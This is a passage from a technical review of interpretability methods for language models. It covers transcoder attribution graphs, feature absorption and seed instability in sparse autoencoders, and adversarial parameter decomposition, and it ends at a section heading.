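Because of the second step, everything between two latents is linear, so the incoming edges of a latent add up to its value before its threshold. Influence also counts indirect paths. For example, suppose "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies another 10% of that directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. If A is the table of all such shares, taken without their signs, the influence table is

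A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Removing minor nodes this way typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

In the Dallas graph, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas", and latents for "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". The graph suggests that the model takes two steps and uses a more direct association at the same time.

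Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. Pushing the "Dallas" latents to negative values weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups before running these experiments, so they could not fit them to the results.

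Lindsey and colleagues judge that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended the approach in work published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries.

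The grouping by hand also raises doubts about whether single latents are the right units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, although many latents promoted the word in narrower contexts. The latents also seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew.

### Errors, attention and inactive latents

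A graph with error nodes agrees exactly with the model on the prompt it was built for. Shi and colleagues note that this agreement is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. An error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so tracing stops when it reaches one. For example, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out why a model had refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

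The replacement score measures this problem as the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. On one prompt about patents, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each node's explained inputs, was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78).

Attention is missing from the graph for a different reason. How much one token attends to another depends on a product of activations at both, so explaining it would require edges from pairs of latents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Holding the attention pattern fixed avoids the need for these edges, but the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

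Sometimes the graph leaves out the step that explains the model's output. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model selected that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", back to the option marked B without explaining how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

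Graphs also normally show only active latents, but a latent's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for declining to answer are active unless latents for familiar names suppress them. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one, but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

### The same output by a different route

The deeper problem is that a transcoder could match an MLP's output by a different method than the MLP uses, and sparsity can encourage this. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting a list. Many algorithms can do it, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which one was used.

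Suppose an MLP rotates a two-dimensional input by 90 degrees, and the training inputs all have length 1 and point to one of the twelve hours on a clock. A transcoder can reproduce the rotation with four latents, one each for the positive and negative parts of each coordinate. Eight of the twelve inputs then activate two latents. The transcoder can also use one latent for each hour, which writes the correct output for that hour. With a threshold of 0.9, only one of these latents is active at a time, because the directions of neighbouring hours have a dot product of 0.87. Both transcoders have zero error, but the second is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favours a lookup table over a rotation.

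The MLP and the transcoder behave differently away from the training data. If we halve the length of the input, the MLP's output also halves, but the transcoder's output is zero because none of its latents reaches its threshold. Their gradients also differ. If the input moves slightly sideways from an hour, the MLP's output changes, while the transcoder's stays the same.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might behave this way. They hope that using varied data and matching every layer, rather than only the final output, makes this less likely. Braun and colleagues had matched later activations for the same reason. But cross-layer transcoders add their own risk, because their latents can skip steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph has latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer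 graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the exchange also happens in the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the philosophical point that a behavioural test, such as matching outputs, cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always behave alike, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Experiments such as the California swap are more informative because the researchers change the transcoder's latents but observe the effect in the original model.

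However, parts of these experiments are almost bound to succeed. A latent's direct effect on the next latent follows from the fixed weights between them, so predicting it correctly is only weak evidence for the graph. Testing whether later steps in a chain respond as predicted is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents at once and, for each group, reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They often had to set latents well below zero to change the model's answer, which suggests that the groups capture only part of the mechanism.

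In one broader test, on 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and compared the change in later latents with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a reasonable guide to which latents affect each other. In another, they made the same change to the original model and to the version with error nodes, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The disagreement grew from layer to layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction, so a long chain in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

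Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied the gradient test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, comparing the Jacobian of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of the transcoder meant to imitate it. Most of the agreement came from latents that closely copied a single MLP neuron, and the other latents agreed much less. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the full MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

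This is some of the most direct evidence for the objection, but a gradient test can be too strict. The clock table fails the test at every hour, yet it gives the right answer for every input in the training data. Whether the failure matters depends on whether we want to know how the layer works or only what it does on familiar inputs.

### Replacements that keep more of the original

A sparse layer could use a richer building block than a latent that writes one fixed direction. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues proposed approximating an MLP with many small linear maps, only a few of which are active for each token. They describe the work as preliminary. In the clock example, a single map could perform the whole rotation and would also give the right output for shorter inputs. Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a closely related design,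 Mixture of Decoders. Each active part in these designs is harder to describe than an ordinary latent, because its output depends on more than one number.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead kept only the MLP's own most active neurons for each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the MLP with this approximation changed the model's output probabilities less than replacing it with a transcoder, although it reconstructed the MLP's output much worse. Adding more terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct apparently does not affect the model's behaviour, which is the same weakness that end-to-end training was meant to correct in SAEs.

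## Would another dictionary find the same units?

If latents are the network's own units, the ones we find should depend on the network and not on the dictionary's settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The SAEs they tested did not produce such a set. An SAE's latents change with the size of the dictionary and the sparsity level, and often with the random starting values used in training. This is partly because the sparsity objective can reward the wrong latents even when the reconstruction is perfect.

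### Splitting

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken's team found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a wider dictionary, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because the parts are easy to find and some tasks need the finer distinction.

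However, the objective can reward splitting even when the data has no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on synthetic data with only two true features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents. In GPT-2 small, Makelov's team also found that at least ten latents split up a simple two-valued property, the order of two names in a sentence. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme.

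### Absorption

In a more harmful kind of splitting, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" along a direction w₁ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction w₂, both at strength 1. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is w₁ + w₂, while the activation for any other S-word is w₁. A dictionary with one latent for each feature gives "short" the code (1, 1), which has an L1 norm of 2.

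Another dictionary can reconstruct the same activations with a smaller penalty. It keeps w₁ as the direction of the "starts with S" latent, but points the "short" latent along (w₁ + w₂)/1.41, which already includes "starts with S". The encoder for "starts with S" takes the dot product with w₁ − w₂, which is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". The code for "short" becomes (0, 1.41), so only one latent is active and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41. If 30% of tokens start with S and a third of those are "short", the average L1 norm falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

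Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They prove that, for a family of dictionaries like these, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof doesn't show that the best possible dictionary always absorbs, but they also observed absorption in training. They trained an SAE on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when another could occur only alongside it. Superposition played no part, since there was room for every feature. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent stayed weakly active in most cases where it should have been fully active.

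The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its cosine similarity with a linear probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Deleting this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the model did use "starts with S" for this word, even though the first latent was inactive.

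Researchers can easily overlook this kind of error because the inputs they use to label the latent don't include the missing cases. The error matters most for a latent meant to detect something like deception, because a few unexplained gaps could make it unfit for that use.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 35% in some of them. The exact rates are uncertain because the measure relies on hand-set thresholds. Chanin and colleagues think it probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. They tested only first letters in language models and don't know how common absorption is for more abstract features.

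### Mixing in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but makes latents more likely to mix correlated features. An L1 penalty encourages this mixing, as described earlier, but mixing can also happen without one. Suppose the dictionary in the last example has only one latent. If the latent points along w₁, it misses w₂ on the 10% of tokens that are "short", for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 22.5 degrees towards w₂ makes the reconstruction slightly worse for other S-words but better for "short". The average error falls to 0.06, so the best single latent is a mixture of the two features.

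According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and co-workers call this hedging, and it gets worse as the dictionary narrows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active latents also causes them to mix features, and concluded that many commonly used SAEs are too sparse. A mixed latent may still describe the network accurately, because the network itself may store correlated features together. To find out whether it does, we would need evidence about how the network uses those features.

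Matryoshka SAEs, the nested dictionaries mentioned earlier, can reduce absorption. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the smallest group has only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is inactive on "short", the group reconstructs none of the activation and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active at strength 1, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.10 to the group's average error. With λ = 0.2, it saves only about 0.01 in the L1 penalty, so it no longer lowers the loss. But the smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary, and tilting its latent towards "short" would lower its loss further, which brings back the mixing.

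Shi and colleagues report that, on SAEBench, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every kind of SAE except Matryoshka. At the larger size, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures, although their reconstruction was average for their sparsity. A later audit advised against using two of the eight measures and did not test the one for absorption. The Matryoshka method assumes a hierarchy from general to specific, so finding such a hierarchy in the trained dictionary doesn't show that the network has one.

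### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

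Cosine similarity served as a guide because testing every combination would take too long. Latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error when added to it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below this threshold, including one for "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete as well as less detailed.

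Each of the other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that it combined them, like a latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square". To test this, the team trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein using latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

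The parts often made sense. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the team did not test whether GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. The experiment shows that many latents in a large dictionary can be broken down further, but it does not show that the smaller parts are the network's units.

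### Changing only the random seed

Two SAEs can also differ when they have the same size and training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The two SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 latents for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

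Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were harder to label on average, but some had clear labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other SAE was unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss units that another run finds.

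Leask and colleagues found much better agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, with 94% of latents shared between SAEs of the same size for GPT-2 small. Their SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and the pair they compared had only 3,072 latents, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used larger TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs. They also found that agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training.

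In the largest of these studies, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most latents were near one extreme or the other. The team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They also tested other kinds of SAE on the same layer:

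| Kind of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but gave the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU explained nearly as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off between stability and reconstruction isn't strict. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were unstable.

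The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often described surface patterns such as fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

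Several methods try to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It had far more stable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. This method requires training several SAEs first, and the team doesn't claim that a single run could do as well. Archetypal SAEs instead tie each direction to examples in the data. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Brzozowski and Chung showing that the reported stability of archetypal SAEs came from giving every run the same starting point, and that the method had no advantage when the starting points were independent.

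### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

We can expect different runs to find the same answer only if the data determine one. Suppose we already know the dictionary D and that at most K features are active at once. Then each activation has only one code if every set of 2K directions in D is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a combination of the others. If two different codes z and z′ gave the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries, some set of 2K directions would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition.

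A layer needs at least 2K dimensions to meet this condition. The earlier example with three directions in a plane meets it for K = 1 but not for K = 2, which is why the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) gave the same activation.

Dictionary learning has to find the directions too, which requires varied data. A classical result in sparse coding also assumes that the activations contain no noise and that the data include more than K sufficiently varied examples of every possible combination of K features. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that describes each activation with K active features has the same directions, apart from their order and scale. With 50,000 features and 50 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations, so no dataset could contain them all. Later results require fewer combinations, but we don't know whether the activations of any language model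 meet even these weaker requirements.

Even if a unique set of true features exists, an SAE might not find it. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training loss has many local minima, where no small change to the SAE lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues note that, in the cases Cui and colleagues analysed, even the best possible SAE recovered the true features only if they were extremely sparse.

Variety is necessary because features that always occur together can be impossible to tell apart from activations alone. If two features are always active at equal strength, the data contain only multiples of w₁ + w₂. Any other pair of directions with the same sum fits equally well, as does a single latent along the sum. If their strengths vary separately, the activations cover part of a plane, but many pairs of directions in that plane can still reconstruct them with two active latents. Sparsity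 helps only if one feature is sometimes absent or nearly absent, because the activations then reveal the other's direction. Otherwise we need other information, such as that the next layer responds to w₁ but not to w₂.

Gerasimov and colleagues think a similar ambiguity explains many of the unstable latents. They built synthetic data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness condition fails for those 20 when several are active. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes.

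In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied similar regions across runs, although their individual directions differed. This suggests that the runs divide the same information in different ways, and that groups of latents may be more reproducible than single ones. But these regions effectively covered about 60% of the layer's dimensions, far more than a plane's two, and the researchers acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

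### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

It should be hard to get a good interpretability score from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its starting activation.

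A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used the labels to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text matched what had activated the latent. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. They were near chance in another control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The scores therefore depend on some consistent structure in the input, but latents can score well even if the model they come from has learned nothing.

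Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves this. If an activation is Dz, where z is a sparse code, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse code and a new dictionary, WD. The other is that random networks make their inputs sparser or even create sparse structure. In toy experiments, SAEs could describe word vectors with sparser codes after the vectors passed through a small random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations but could not tell which matters more.

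Heap and colleagues found a difference between random and trained models that the scores did not reflect. Latents for random models tended to respond to just one or a few different tokens at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real there.

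The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are the reverse control, with a trained model but an SAE whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored 0.87 on automated labelling, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did equally well on a test of editing facts in one layer. The unfrozen parts still learned, so these SAEs were not completely random. They also did worse than ordinary SAEs when a classifier could use five latents rather than one. In Makelov's task with two names, where a few edits had to control the model's answer, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. Tests of precise control therefore seem better than labelling scores at showing what an SAE has learned.

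Stability across seeds is another check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the latents were stable, although many got high labelling scores. A latent that reappears across runs is thus more likely to reflect something the network learned. But it may still be the wrong unit, because every run has the same objective and may produce the same error. Absorption, for example, lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed.

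### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the best one for the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a concept with one latent differed between datasets.

That is enough for detecting a topic or steering a model, but not for listing everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that such a list could let researchers check that a model will never lie. Not finding a latent for lying in one dictionary would be weak evidence, because a dictionary trained with another size or seed might contain one. Even if researchers found one, it might not activate in some cases of lying because more specific latents had absorbed those cases.

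## Can the weights be decomposed instead of the activations?

Several of LIB's developers have moved on to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Their latest method works on a small language model, where it can break attention into readable parts and shows little sign of feature splitting. But it takes far more compute than a transcoder, the parts it finds differ between training runs, and an outside test on larger models gave poor results.

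### Why move to the weights?

A transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates. It is usually much wider, so it can compute things that the layer can't, such as the lookup table in the clock example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers would need a fairly clear idea of how the network computes before they could choose a replacement that computes in the same way. The mismatch also means that an engineer can't tell from a finding about latents which weights to change.

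Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components. Each component is a list of the same length, and together they add up to the original. Removing some components gives a network with different weights but the same arrangement of layers and nonlinear functions.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might be spread across many neurons in several layers, but a single direction in the space of all weights could still hold it. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on other inputs.

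### From whole-network components to rank-one parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD trains a set of components to add up to the network's weights. It also trains each component to be as simple as possible, and the set to reproduce the network's output using as few components as possible on each input. To limit the number used, APD estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to an output, runs the network with only the top-ranked components, and trains them to match the original output. To keep components simple, it penalises the singular values of their matrices, which favours components that involve few directions and few layers.

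APD recovered the known parts of three toy models with only small errors. One model stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. (The model with too few neurons is the disputed 50-neuron network described earlier.)

But every APD component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, which they wouldn't know for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed altogether.

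Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems that June. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. A subcomponent measures how strongly the input x points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u:

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u.

A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify, instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Goodfire, the AI company where all three researchers now work, notes that such a decomposition also implies a way to divide up the activations.

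SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of each subcomponent's causal importance. A value of 0 means the network can do without the subcomponent on this input, and 1 means it can't. To train these predictions, SPD weakens the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant by random amounts, sometimes removing them entirely, and penalises any change in the output. It succeeded on APD's toy models and on two harder ones that APD had struggled with: a superposition model with an extra matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of the model whose functions are spread over layers.

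Christensen and Smith (2025) independently extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a sequence. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". However, Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested SPD on a language model with ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

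### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a test to the training. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Including Δ makes the parts add up exactly to the original weights. VPD always treats Δ as unimportant, and training keeps it small.

A separate neural network reads the model's activations and predicts the importance g_c of every subcomponent at every token. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by

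m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c,

where r_c is a number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the subcomponent always stays at full strength. If it is 0, the multiplier equals r_c, so the subcomponent can have any strength from nothing to full. If the importance is 0.6 and r_c is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

1. the change in the model's output when the values of r_c are random;
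2. the change in the output when a second optimiser, the adversary, searches for the most damaging values of r_c;
3. the total importance of all subcomponents, so that few count as important on any input;
4. a frequency penalty, which favours subcomponents that are important on fewer inputs;
5. the size of Δ.

The method includes a frequency penalty because a rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it. The penalty for a subcomponent that is important at s token positions is s · log₂(1 + s). Suppose a subcomponent is important at 512 positions, half of them for each job. Splitting it into two, one for each job, leaves the total importance at 512 but lowers the total penalty from about 4,609 to 4,099. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident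 that this is the best way to measure simplicity.

### Why every combination has to work

Suppose that, on some input, one subcomponent adds 5 to the score of a possible next word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only tests removing all the unimportant parts together could label both as unimportant. Removing only one of them changes the score by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

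Random ablation can detect this error, but it greatly underestimates the worst case. For one pair, random values change the score by 5(r₁ − r₂), which has a standard deviation of about 2. For 100 such pairs, most of the changes cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of about 20. An adversary that removes every negative part and keeps every positive one changes the score by 500.

Testing every combination also rules out a decomposition that acts as a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have many components, each producing the right output for one training input and marked as important only for that input. One more component, never marked as important, would make the components sum to the real weights. Running only the important component would give the right output on every training input, but the components would not explain how the network works. This decomposition fails the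 test because the supposedly unimportant components interfere with the output when they are added back in arbitrary combinations. Ordinary transcoder training does not include this test.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, though. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise, and most of it cancels. An adversary could produce a large change by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same choices for every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

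### A test on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 of these remained in use after training. At each token position, an average of 205 subcomponents, or about 2% of those in use, had an importance above zero.

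The original model had a loss of 2.71. Without Δ, the decomposed model's loss was close to this or clearly higher, depending on which subcomponents stayed on.

| Subcomponents that stay on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

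The result with all subcomponents on shows only that they add up to nearly the right weights. The loss of 2.94 is more informative because it was measured with only the 205 or so subcomponents that VPD identifies as important. When the GPT-4 dictionary replaced one layer's activations, the resulting loss corresponded to about 10% of the pretraining compute, whereas VPD replaced matrices throughout the model. But this comparison is loose because the two models differ greatly in size and training.

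The decomposition was much less robust to the adversary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 optimisation steps, 1.35 with 40, 3.8 with 80, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. At a divergence of 0.83, the words the original model predicts lose a little over half their probability, on a geometric average, and at a divergence of 40 they lose almost all of it. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions. Some of this may be the harmless noise that a strong adversary can exploit, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

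### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues first compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. VPD had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had learned to match the output of each layer.

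The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output too. During this training, each transcoder received either the original model's activations or activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Transcoders trained each way were then tested with both types of input.

| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with altered activations |
|---|---|---|
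| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat or matched VPD under the test condition they were trained for, but did far worse under the other condition. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of computing what each MLP computes. VPD's stability across the two conditions is some evidence that it stays closer to the original mechanism. That stability may also reflect VPD's training, in which random ablations exposed it to conditions resembling both tests.

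An intruder test measures how easy a part is to interpret by having a language model pick out the one text that doesn't activate the part from several that do. VPD's subcomponents scored competitively with the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Splitting and random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues trained four VPD decompositions, from half to four times the original size, and counted the subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder latents rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This fits the argument about lookup tables, since extra, narrower parts would interfere when they were turned back on.

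They also compared small and large decompositions directly. In the smaller of two transcoder dictionaries, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents when the smallest VPD version was matched against the largest. The VPD result is weaker than it looks, because a subcomponent with no close match can't have two, and VPD subcomponents often have no close match even in a decomposition of the same size.

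Between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity of a write direction u to its closest match was 0.48. It was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. For whole VPD subcomponents, which include both read and write directions, it was 0.28. Subcomponents before training had a similarity of 0.01, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance, but they don't find the same set of subcomponents.

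Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. If they are right, VPD's parts could each describe something real without being the network's only possible units.

### Attention across several heads

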